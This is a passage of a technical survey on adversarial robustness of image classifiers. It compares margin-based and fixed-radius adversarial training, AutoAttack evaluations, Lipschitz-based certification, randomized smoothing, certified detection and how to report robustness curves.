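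The ℓ∞ tests used 320 attacks per image on each network, at sizes up to 32/255. At 8/255, the MMA network with the cap of 32/255 had 47.18% robust accuracy, and adversarial training at 8/255 had 46.47%. The difference was larger at 16/255, where the figures were 18.91% and 12.33%. The MMA network averaged 29.39% over unperturbed accuracy and all eight attack sizes, but a network trained with TRADES averaged 30.46%. This average is nearly proportional to the capped average margin, which MMA training is supposed to maximise. TRADES uses a single radius and adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on how much the output changes within it.

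### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested published defences with a set of attacks that needs no tuning. They attributed earlier overestimates of robustness partly to the fixed step size of the standard gradient attack. Their version of that attack starts with a step size of twice the perturbation radius. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point found so far.

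They also replaced the loss that the attack tries to raise. Cross-entropy has almost no gradient when a network is very confident, so a network can hide its weak points just by multiplying its scores. Their alternative is

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it unchanged.

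AutoAttack combines four attacks: the new gradient attack with cross-entropy; the same attack with the new loss, aimed at each of nine rival classes in turn; FAB, which looks for the shortest perturbation; and a gradient-free random search. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Of 49 networks without random components, 48 had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their papers reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

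| Network | Test | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 47.18% | 41.44% |
| Madry and colleagues, fixed radius | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| MMA training | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 66.18% | 66.09% |
| MMA training | MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 92.59% | 91.40% |
| Madry and colleagues, fixed radius | MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 89.62% | 88.50% |

The targeted attack accounts for most of the drop on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞. Under an untargeted attack with the new loss, the MMA network kept 50.26% accuracy. Targeting each rival class reduced this to 41.74%. For the network of Madry and colleagues, the same change lowered accuracy by only 1.75 points. The MMA network's scores apparently weakened the untargeted attack much more, although Ding and colleagues had found no masking when they tested 100 images with a gradient-free attack.

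The new figures refute the claim that MMA training matches the best fixed-radius training at 8/255 in ℓ∞. They don't refute the gradient formula or the observation about small ℓ2 margins, since the ℓ2 score hardly changed. That score, 66.09%, was still the lowest of the five ℓ2 results for CIFAR-10 that Croce and Hein list. But the networks differed in size and training, and a lower score at one radius is weak evidence against a method designed to raise the average margin.

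### Weights and radii for individual images

Xu and colleagues made a better comparison. They trained the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with each method, tuned each for robust accuracy at 8/255, and ran AutoAttack at five ℓ∞ radii. The last column below gives an estimate of the average margin, with each margin capped at 16/255. It is calculated from the area under each method's robust accuracy curve, using straight lines between the measured points.

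| Method | What depends on the image | Accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 | Capped average margin, in 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | nothing | 85.65% | 53.20% | 16.12% | 8.3 |
| TRADES | nothing | 82.92% | 54.28% | 21.59% | 8.6 |
| MMA training | radius | 83.22% | 44.02% | 13.78% | 7.3 |
| GAIRAT | weight, from attack steps | 86.59% | 38.16% | 7.55% | 6.8 |
| MAIL with TRADES | weight, from scores | 83.96% | 50.14% | 16.98% | 8.1 |
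| DyART | weight and boundary point, from the margin | 85.55% | 54.69% | 20.79% | 8.6 |

MMA training did worse than ordinary adversarial training at every radius and had a smaller average margin. These results are stronger evidence against the method than the drop to 41.44%, because they concern the goal Ding and colleagues set.

GAIRAT and MAIL keep the radius the same and give more weight to images that seem close to the boundary. GAIRAT measures closeness by how few steps an attack needs to change the label, and MAIL uses the network's scores. Both measures can be inaccurate, and giving some images more weight leaves less for the rest. GAIRAT had the highest ordinary accuracy in the table, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 15 points lower than that of adversarial training.

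Two further methods, instance-adaptive adversarial training and customised adversarial training, keep a separate radius for each image. They increase it as long as the network still classifies the image correctly after a perturbation of that size. Customised adversarial training also makes the target label less certain as the radius grows. Like MMA training, both methods base the radius on how large a perturbation the network can currently withstand, whereas Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's proposal bases it on the distance to the other class, which doesn't change during training.

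### Following the margin's own gradient

DyART, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses the full formula for the gradient of the margin, including the slope in the divisor. It begins with ten epochs of ordinary training, because the formula applies only to correctly classified images. It then takes 20 steps per image to find the nearest point on a soft boundary like the one in MMA training. Because it merges the rival scores into one smooth maximum, each step takes about the same amount of computation regardless of the number of classes.

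DyART's penalty is proportional to e^(−αR) for a margin R, so it gives more weight to inputs with smaller margins. Xu and colleagues present this as a main feature. But on CIFAR-10 they set α = 3 and the cut-off at 16/255 (about 0.063), so an image on the boundary gets only 1.2 times the weight of one at the cut-off. With these settings, DyART comes close to maximising the capped average margin, as MMA training does. Its ten-point lead over MMA training at 8/255 therefore probably comes mostly from the slope term and the better search.

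Brooks and colleagues found results consistent with this. When they gave Elsayed and colleagues' loss a much more accurate distance, but not the gradient of that distance, the network still had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. DyART reached 33.24% on the same small network, though its ordinary accuracy fell to 72.81%. Brooks and colleagues suspect that the accurate gradient made the difference. They did not train a fixed-radius network for comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether the extra work beats ordinary adversarial training.

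DyART can still narrow some images' margins while widening others', though it does so less often than adversarial training. Xu and colleagues found that a single DyART step on an ordinarily trained network moved the boundary closer to 15.3% of the correctly classified images with margins below 4/255, compared with 29.2% for a step of adversarial training. The theorems about widening a margin don't rule this out, because they apply to one input at a time and a training step changes weights that all the images share.

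### Newer methods

Wang and Liu claim that networks learn hard images too thoroughly during training. Their evidence comes from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose scores changed less under attack, on average, for images it then misclassified than for images it still classified correctly. But the correct class may have had only a small lead over the next-highest class in the misclassified images before the attack. A small change in the scores can erase a lead of 1, while a lead of 10 survives a change three times as large.

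Their method keeps a fixed radius and adds a penalty that makes the scores change steadily along the line from an image to its perturbed version. Adding this penalty to ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 48.00%, and accuracy on unperturbed images rose slightly. They also collected results for a larger network, where MMA training, GAIRAT and MAIL scored between 41.8% and 43.3%, while fixed-radius training with weights averaged over the course of training scored 52.65%. These scores come from different papers with different training recipes, but they are consistent with the comparison by Xu and colleagues.

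Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, vary the radius by class, for data in which some classes are much rarer than others. If the most common class is K_y times as common as class y, and P(y) is the share of images in class y, the radius for class y is

$$r_y = (1 - \alpha)\, r + \alpha\, \frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y') \sqrt{\ln K_{y'}}}\; r .$$

With two classes that make up 90% and 10% of the data, r = 8/255 and α = 0.1, the common class gets a radius of 7.2/255 and the rare one 15.2/255, which keeps the average over all images at 8/255. The common class tends to push the boundary towards the rare one, and the rare class's larger radius counteracts this. The method also raises all the radii gradually from zero, much as Ding and colleagues did to get training to work at 24/255.

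On a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has ten times as many images as the rarest, this raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the rarest 80% of classes from 13.28% to 16.32%, under a standard gradient attack at 8/255. So a non-uniform radius can help when there is a clear reason to vary it, which here is the number of images in each class. Two images of the same class still get the same radius, however far each is from the other classes.

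### The most robust networks use one radius

AutoAttack is still the standard test. *VanillaBench* counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, the newest from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues first and a 2023 network by Wang, Pang and colleagues fifth. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% robust accuracy for the 2023 network, so the best score is higher than that, although *Auto-ART* calls the 2023 network the state of the art. Bartoldson's and Wang's groups both trained with a single radius for all images and added many millions of synthetic images from generative models.

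Synthetic images also raised DyART's ordinary accuracy to 93.69% on the wide residual network in the table above, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 54.69% to 63.89%. That gain of about nine points far exceeds DyART's 0.4-point lead over TRADES without extra data. The network with 70.69% robust accuracy is much larger, so its lead over DyART doesn't prove that training with a single radius is better.

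## Can a margin be proved?

An attack gives only an upper bound on a margin. Proving a lower bound requires a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. If the correct class leads by 3, and a perturbation can reduce that lead by at most 6 per unit of length, then no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the prediction.

### From a logit margin to a radius

Let h(x) be the logit margin at a correctly classified input x. If h has Lipschitz constant L, then

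$$h(x+\delta) \;\ge\; h(x) - L\,\|\delta\| \;>\; 0 \qquad \text{whenever} \qquad \|\delta\| < \frac{h(x)}{L}.$$

The ratio h(x)/L is the certified radius at x. It varies from input to input, although L is the same for the whole network. In the example above, L is 6, so an input with a logit margin of 12 would get a radius of 2 instead of 0.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the radius, because L also becomes ten times larger.

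Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, use a constant L for the whole vector of scores and prove a radius of h(x)/(√2·L) for ℓ2 perturbations. The √2 covers the worst case, in which the correct class's score falls and another class's score rises by the same amount. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the rule for general ℓp norms. Once L is known, certifying an input takes a single pass through the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, count this among the main attractions of ten years of work on such networks.

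### Support vector machines without straight lines

Von Luxburg and Bousquet used the same ratio to generalise the support vector machine in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (2004). Their hard-margin problem is

$$\min_f \; \mathrm{Lip}(f) \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\, f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where Lip(f) is the smallest Lipschitz constant of f. Every training input then has a certified radius of at least 1/Lip(f), which takes the place of 1/‖w‖. If f has to be linear, Lip(f) is the dual norm of w, and for Euclidean distance the problem is the ordinary support vector machine. But f can be any Lipschitz function, and the inputs only need a distance between them, so the method also works for strings compared by edit distance.

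With no restriction on f, we can solve the problem by hand. Let D be the distance between the closest two training inputs with different labels. The score has to change by at least 2 over that distance, so the constant is at least 2/D. With ρ for distance, and X⁺ and X⁻ for the positive and negative training inputs, the function

$$f(x) = \frac{\rho(x, X^-) - \rho(x, X^+)}{D}$$

has exactly this constant and meets every constraint. It predicts the label of the nearest training input, so the nearest-neighbour classifier is a special case as well.

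On the four-point line, D is 2 and f has Lipschitz constant 1. Its scores at 0, 2, 10 and 20 are −1, 1, 5 and −5, so the certified radii are 1, 1, 5 and 5. The decision boundaries are at 1 and 15, so these radii equal the true margins. A single global constant is therefore enough here to prove the full margin at each input, even though the margins differ.

The minimisation doesn't require this, however. Clipping the scores to between −1 and 1 leaves the Lipschitz constant at 1 and still meets the constraints, but reduces every certified radius to 1. A function with constant 1 and its upper boundary at 11 is also optimal. Like the support vector machine, the Lipschitz classifier maximises a single worst-case margin, and any larger radii at individual inputs are a by-product.

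### A constant that holds only nearby

A network's scores may change quickly in one region and slowly in another, and a global constant has to cover the steepest place anywhere. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, use a constant that only has to hold in a ball around the input. If L_R(x) is valid within distance R of x, the certified radius is

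$$\max_{R>0} \; \min\left\{ \frac{h(x)}{L_R(x)},\; R \right\}.$$

For the earlier input with a logit margin of 3, the global constant of 6 certifies a radius of 0.5. Suppose the constant is only 2 within distance 1 of the input. Then 3/2 = 1.5, but that constant may not hold farther away, so the certified radius is min(1, 1.5) = 1. If the constant is 2.4 within distance 1.25, using this larger ball raises the certified radius to 1.25. But if the constant is 3 within distance 1.5, using that ball certifies a radius of only 1.

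For linear classifiers, the formula gives the exact margin. Hein and Andriushchenko also bounded L_R(x) for Gaussian-kernel classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. For deeper networks, the amount of computation grows quickly because the method has to treat almost every path through the network separately.

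They also argued against global constants in principle. They wrote that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them, so its global constant describes only the sharp transitions.

### Is a global constant enough?

That argument depends on which score the classifier uses, and many scores give the same predictions. For any two-class classifier, let g(x) be the signed distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on the positive class's side and negative on the other. A straight path from a point with g = a to a point with g = −b must cross the boundary, so its length is at least a + b. The score g therefore has a global Lipschitz constant of 1, and the certified radius |g(x)|/1 equals the true margin at every input. But nobody can compute g efficiently for a large deep network.

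Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that if some classifier can certify a finite set of inputs at radius r with local constants, then another classifier gives those inputs the same labels and certifies them all at r with one global constant. Inputs with different labels that are both robust at r must be more than 2r apart, so the proof draws the nearest-neighbour boundary between them and uses the distance to that boundary as the score. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not be able to find such a network even if it exists.

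Their training method adds one output to the network, which stands for "cannot certify". Its score is

$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne j} \big\{ f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\, r \big\},$$

where j is the predicted class and K_i is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of score i. This is the highest value a rival could reach within radius r, raised further by the most the predicted class could lose. If the predicted class still has the highest score, the prediction holds throughout the ball. Otherwise the network declines to answer. Training is then ordinary classification in which "cannot certify" is never the right label, so the loss discourages any unnecessary steepness.

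The radius r is the same for every training image. Tsuzuku and colleagues also require a single radius, c, and add √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class before they compute the loss. They note that a very large c makes a constant function the best solution. Both methods certify a different radius at each input but train for one radius chosen in advance.

### What the bound gives away

Computing a deep network's exact Lipschitz constant is generally NP-hard. The usual upper bound, suggested by Szegedy and colleagues, is the product of the layers' spectral norms. ReLU has a constant of 1, so it doesn't change the product. This bound can be much larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first feature by 3 and the second by ⅓, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has spectral norm 3, so the bound is 9, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged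 and have a constant of 1.

Some of the lost radius comes from the loose product and some from using a global constant instead of a local one. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated both losses for a small network trained without any robustness penalty. The computed bound was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find, but that slope was only 1.13 times a typical local one. The shortest perturbation that the DeepFool attack found was 1.82 times as long as the radius certified with the local slope. So for this network, a perfect local constant would have gained little over a perfect global one.

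Leino and colleagues made similar measurements on networks they had trained to have a small global bound, and the pattern is the opposite:

| Network | Computed bound ÷ global constant | Global constant ÷ average local constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tsuzuku and colleagues, no penalty | 39.9 | 1.1 |
| Leino and colleagues, MNIST | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Leino and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Leino and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet | 2.1 | 7.4 |

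All the constants in the denominators come from searches for steep places, so their true values may be larger. Still, training against the product bound apparently makes it fairly tight, and the remaining loss then comes mostly from steep places far from the data. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues calculate that replacing the computed bound with the steepest slope they found would raise certified robust accuracy from 58% to 64%.

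Software usually computes a spectral norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If the iteration stops early, the resulting Lipschitz constant is too small and the certificate proves nothing. Underestimating the norm during training doesn't invalidate the final certificate, as long as the final constant is computed properly, but it can produce a network with low certified accuracy. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, trained a network with only two iterations from a random start at each training step. It reached 76.7% ordinary accuracy but only 0.5% certified accuracy.

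### Training with local bounds

Huang and colleagues make the product bound local by finding units that cannot change near a given input. A ReLU unit whose input stays negative throughout the ball outputs zero there, so they can delete its row from one weight matrix and its column from the next. Deleting rows and columns never increases a spectral norm. They also cap each unit's output at a learned threshold, so a unit far above the threshold is constant too.

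In their example, three features pass through two layers, each of which multiplies them by 3, 2 and 1 and keeps every unit's output between 0 and 1. A last layer adds up the results. The global bound is 3 × 3 × √3, or about 15.6. Around the input (1, −1, 0), with perturbations of up to 0.1, the first unit receives between 2.7 and 3.3 and stays at 1, while the second receives a negative number and stays at 0. Only the third varies, so the local bound is 1. The network's output at this input is 1. If it predicts "positive" above ½, the lead is ½, and the global bound certifies a radius of 0.03, while the local bound certifies 0.1, the full radius of the ball in which it holds.

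The gain on real images is much smaller. These results are for the same convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14):

| Activation | Method | Constant | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Leino and colleagues | global | 70.7% | 49.3% |
| ReLU | BCP | global, with limits on each unit | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| ReLU | Huang and colleagues | local | 70.7% | 54.3% |
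| MaxMin | Leino and colleagues | global | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| MaxMin | Huang and colleagues | local | 77.4% | 60.7% |

MaxMin sorts pairs of values, so unlike ReLU it never shortens a vector. The global method gained 9.1 points from switching from ReLU to MaxMin, while switching from a global to a local bound with MaxMin gained 2.3 points. The activation function probably also explains most of the lead that Leino and colleagues reported for their global method over BCP, which uses some local information, because BCP is ahead in this table when both use ReLU. Leino and colleagues found their method's lead intriguing and suggested that the method gives training a better objective.

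The local bound helps mainly when it is used during training. Applying it to an already trained BCP network raised certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%. Even in the ReLU network that Huang and colleagues trained with local bounds, the global bound alone certified 51.0% of the test images, while the local bound certified 54.3%. That network's global bound was 7.89, and its average local bound was 6.68. Each epoch of training with local bounds took 69.8 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds for the global method.

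Neither kind of bound can certify a network that wasn't trained for certification. Huang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network that kept 70.8% accuracy under a standard gradient attack at 36/255. Its global bound was about 22,700 and its average local bound about 18,500. With the global bound and the √2 rule, an image would need a logit margin of about 4,500 to be certified at this radius. Certified accuracy was zero even with the local bounds. Many of the test images may well have margins above 36/255, but these bounds can't prove it.

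### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly tried to make the global bound tight by design. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so a stack of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and the product bound is exact for them. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation. Earlier methods trained ordinary matrices and converted them to orthogonal ones at every step.

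*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal matrices directly by multiplying each one by a small rotation. Because the rotations are small, the first few terms of a series approximate them well, and a correction after each epoch removes the accumulated error. The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead of convolutions.

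The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues that also has a constant of 1 by design. All radii are in ℓ2, and "synthetic" means training included images from a generative model.

| Data set | Network | Parameters | Synthetic | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
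| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | | |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | | |

With global constants, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 has risen from 58.4% to 81.7% in five years. This rise is about ten times the gain Huang and colleagues got from local bounds. More data and larger networks account for part of it, so local bounds may still offer further gains. Without synthetic images, the larger LipNeXt does better than the smaller one at 36/255 but worse at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

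On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a radius of 1. It certified 22.4% of the test images. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison certified 14.2%, but it had only 51 million parameters. The new network's ordinary accuracy was 41.0%, sixteen percentage points lower than the network they trained for a radius of 36/255. Each training epoch took 17.8 minutes on the equivalent of one machine with eight H100 processors.

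These radii are small. The largest in the table, 108/255 (about 0.42), is below the usual benchmark radius of 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks. The guarantees are even weaker for ℓ∞ attacks, because an ℓ∞ perturbation can change every input value at once. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate of 108/255 only covers ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 2/255. Leino and colleagues found that multiplying layer norms in ℓ∞ instead gives a loose bound, so it doesn't help much.

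### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids bounding the network at all. It classifies many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the version most people use in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If the noise has standard deviation σ in every feature and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above ½, the smoothed classifier's prediction holds within an ℓ2 radius of

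$$R(x) = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a share of 80% certifies a radius of 0.21 and a share of 99% certifies 0.58.

The formula comes from the least robust network that gives the winning class a share p of the votes. That network has a straight boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input. If an attacker moves the input by t towards the boundary, the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), which reaches ½ when t = σΦ⁻¹(p). For any network, then, the score Φ⁻¹(p) can't fall by more than 1/σ per unit of distance. Smoothing is therefore another Lipschitz certificate, with one global constant, 1/σ, and a different radius at each input.

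Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the method samples the noise and uses a lower confidence limit on p. The proof therefore has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1% per input. The number of samples also limits the radius, so even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is about 0.99993 and the certified radius is 3.8σ. Larger radii require more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

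In the comparison by Leino and colleagues, smoothing took more than ten hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test set, while their own network took 0.4 seconds. Their results are evenly split, although they write that smoothing typically certifies more inputs. Smoothing did better on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 (64.2% against 58.4%) and on MNIST at 0.3, and worse on MNIST at 1.58 and on Tiny-ImageNet. Smoothing has a clearer lead at larger radii on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues reported 37% certified accuracy at radius 1 in 2019, above LipNeXt's 22.4%.

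Training can enlarge these radii too. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, add to an ordinary loss a penalty proportional to

$$\max\{0,\; \gamma - R(x)\}$$

for each correctly classified input. Votes don't change smoothly with the weights, so MACER computes R(x) from the network's average probabilities over several noisy copies. It needs no attack during training, because R(x) is already a formula that gradient descent can follow. An input stops counting once its radius reaches the cap γ, as in MMA training, but MACER enlarges an estimate of a provable radius, not a distance found by an attack. The cap has a second use here: Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep as p approaches 1, and without a cap the inputs that are already safest could dominate training.

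### Certified detection

A classifier can also refuse to answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, prove a guarantee for this in work from October 2026. Let q(z) be the lead of whichever class the network predicts at z. Suppose an attacker changes the prediction by moving x to x + δ. The old class led the new one by at least q(x) before the move, and the new class leads the old one by at least q(x + δ) after it. The difference between these two scores has therefore changed by at least the sum of the two leads, which gives

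$$q(x) + q(x+\delta) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\, L\, \|\delta\|.$$

The defender sees only x + δ and doesn't know q(x), but q(x) can't be negative. So a system that refuses every input with a lead of at most √2·L·r will refuse every successful attack of length up to r, whatever method produced it.

This is the same as refusing any input whose own certified radius is r or less, as the extra output added by Leino and colleagues does. The four-point line has boundaries at 1 and 15. If the attacker has a budget of 5, the rule refuses to label the point 4, so nobody has to decide whether it is a disguised negative or a genuine positive. But the rule also refuses all four original inputs, since none of their margins exceeds 5. With a budget of 2, it accepts the inputs at 10 and 20 and refuses those at 0 and 2.

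Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network with a known constant of 1. The rule detected every successful attack, as it must if the constant is correct. It also rejected 10.5% of unperturbed images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1. Their discussion gives 35–41% for the fully certified rule at 0.5, but their results give those figures for two other detectors, which only estimate the constant.

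They report that a detector using SortNet's own certified radii refused far more, 86% at a radius of 0.5. With the same network, the same images and the same constant, the two rules would refuse the same inputs. The difference must therefore come from how each radius was calculated, and it isn't evidence that the new inequality is stronger. For example, a factor of √2 in one calculation and 2 in the other would produce a gap in this direction.

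The two other detectors work with ordinary pretrained networks, whose global constants are unknown or useless. Each attacks the input it receives and uses the change in the lead to estimate a local constant. One of them also searches for a nearby point where the lead is especially large. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.1, it caught every successful attack on a vision transformer and refused only 3.6% of unperturbed images. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.5, it refused 93.6% of unperturbed images. Adversarial training enlarged that network's margins, which reduced the figure to 32.2%.

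Zhang and colleagues call an individual detection certified if the estimated constant is at least as large as their inequality requires for that attack. Checking this requires the original, unperturbed input, which researchers have in an experiment but a deployed system doesn't. The system therefore can't determine which of its refusals are certified. The certified share also depends on the attack. For the second detector on a ResNet-50 at a radius of 0.1, it was 63.8% under a standard gradient attack. Under an attack designed to evade detection, it was 11.6%, although the detector still caught 99% of the successful attacks. A more cautious estimate of the constant raised the certified share to 92.6%. The guarantee for a network with a known constant doesn't vary with the attack in this way.

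## Which margins should a robustness test report?

A test that measures the margin at every input can report the robust accuracy at one radius, the whole curve of robust accuracy against radius, or the list of margins. Each option gives more information than the one before it.

Here are three models with the same five inputs, of which the first two are malicious files and the rest are harmless.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
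|---|---|---|---|
| 1, malicious | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 2, malicious | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 3, harmless | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4, harmless | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5, harmless | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| **Smallest margin** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average margin** | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| **Robust accuracy at radius 2.5** | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| **Robust accuracy at radius 3.5** | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The curves of A and B cross at radius 3. A is ahead from 1 up to 3, and B is ahead from 3 up to 8, so if a laboratory tests at a single radius, the winner depends on which radius it chooses. B and C have identical curves, but C is far safer if attackers only ever disguise malicious files, because it protects both malicious files against a budget of 5 and B protects neither. The list shows this difference, and a separate curve for the malicious files would too.

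### Crossings in real networks

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, reviewed 22 papers on robustness from three machine learning conferences and found that 12 tested at only one radius. They also proved that two classifiers' robust accuracy curves can cross any number of times. However we divide a finite list of radii between two classifiers, some data set on a line gives each classifier the higher robust accuracy at exactly the radii assigned to it. The classifiers in the proof are two thresholds, one near the negative inputs and one near the positive inputs, with margins that alternate in size.

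The same thing happens with trained networks. These are their results for small CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attacks, converted from errors to robust accuracy:

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regulariser with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
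| Margin regulariser for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last of the four robust methods at 8/255. The one-point gap between it and the third-place method at 8/255 means little, but its 5-point lead over the provable bound at the smallest radius becomes a 19-point deficit at the largest. The attack used default settings, so all these figures are upper bounds, and some could be loose.

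Scionis and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 larger robust networks. When they varied the radius, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two in the ℓ∞ ranking. Each curve is based on 1,000 images, so the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, and some of the moves between networks with similar accuracy may be noise. They found only one ℓ∞ pair whose curves cross above the benchmark radius, so most of the reordering on ImageNet must happen at smaller radii, where ordinary accuracy matters more. The benchmark ranking seems fairly reliable for ℓ∞ attacks larger than the benchmark's.

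A curve can also show that training is too closely tuned to one radius. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Risse and colleagues found that the curves for a margin regulariser change slope near 0.1, the radius used in training. They read this as a possible sign of overfitting, in which training moves the boundary only just past that distance from an input. A test at 0.1 would count every such input as a success.

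A curve measured in one norm doesn't describe robustness in every norm. For a linear classifier, changing the norm multiplies all the margins by the same factor, which only rescales the curve horizontally. But the factor usually differs between two linear classifiers, so curves that cross in ℓ2 may not cross in ℓ∞.

Limited computation is a weaker reason to test at only one radius than it used to be. AutoAttack has to run again for every radius, whereas an attack that looks for the shortest successful perturbation returns a distance for each image, and those distances give the whole curve of robust accuracy against radius. Scionis and colleagues combined several such attacks, allowing 4,000 to 12,000 passes through the network per image. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 for a single radius. With 12,000 passes, their curves came at least as close as AutoAttack's to the best estimate available on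 12 of 13 new networks in ℓ2 and 10 of 13 in ℓ∞. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the best estimate came from the same pool of attacks.

They also propose a way to rank networks without choosing a radius. Their Defense Optimality Index divides the area under a network's curve by the area under the curve of a hypothetical network whose margin at each input is the largest that any network in the pool achieves there. The divisor is the same for every network, so the index ranks networks by area, and therefore by average margin. With A and B as the pool, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.88, although A is safer against every budget from 1 up to 3.

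### What the attacker can choose

If an attacker with a known budget r gets one input at random, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − ρ(r), where ρ(r) is the robust accuracy at r. The defender therefore needs to know only one point on the robust accuracy curve.

If the budget is unknown, the defender can average the curve over the plausible budgets. When every budget from 0 to R is equally likely, the chance that a random input withstands the attack is the average margin, with each margin capped at R, divided by R. This chance is 93% for A and 73% for B when R = 3, and 40% for A and 53% for B when R = 8. Ranking by the uncapped average still involves a choice of radius, because it assumes that budgets as large as the largest margin are as likely as small ones.

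Now let the attacker have k files, drawn independently from the same distribution, and send whichever is easiest to disguise. At least one of them is vulnerable with probability

$$1 - \rho(r)^k .$$

If robust accuracy is 99%, the attacker's chance of success is 1% with one file, 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Extra files never change which of two models is safer at a given radius, but they change which part of the robust accuracy curve matters. An attacker with a hundred files has an even chance of success at the radius where robust accuracy drops to 99.3%. As the number of files k grows, only the part of the curve near 100% matters, and in the limit only the smallest margin does.

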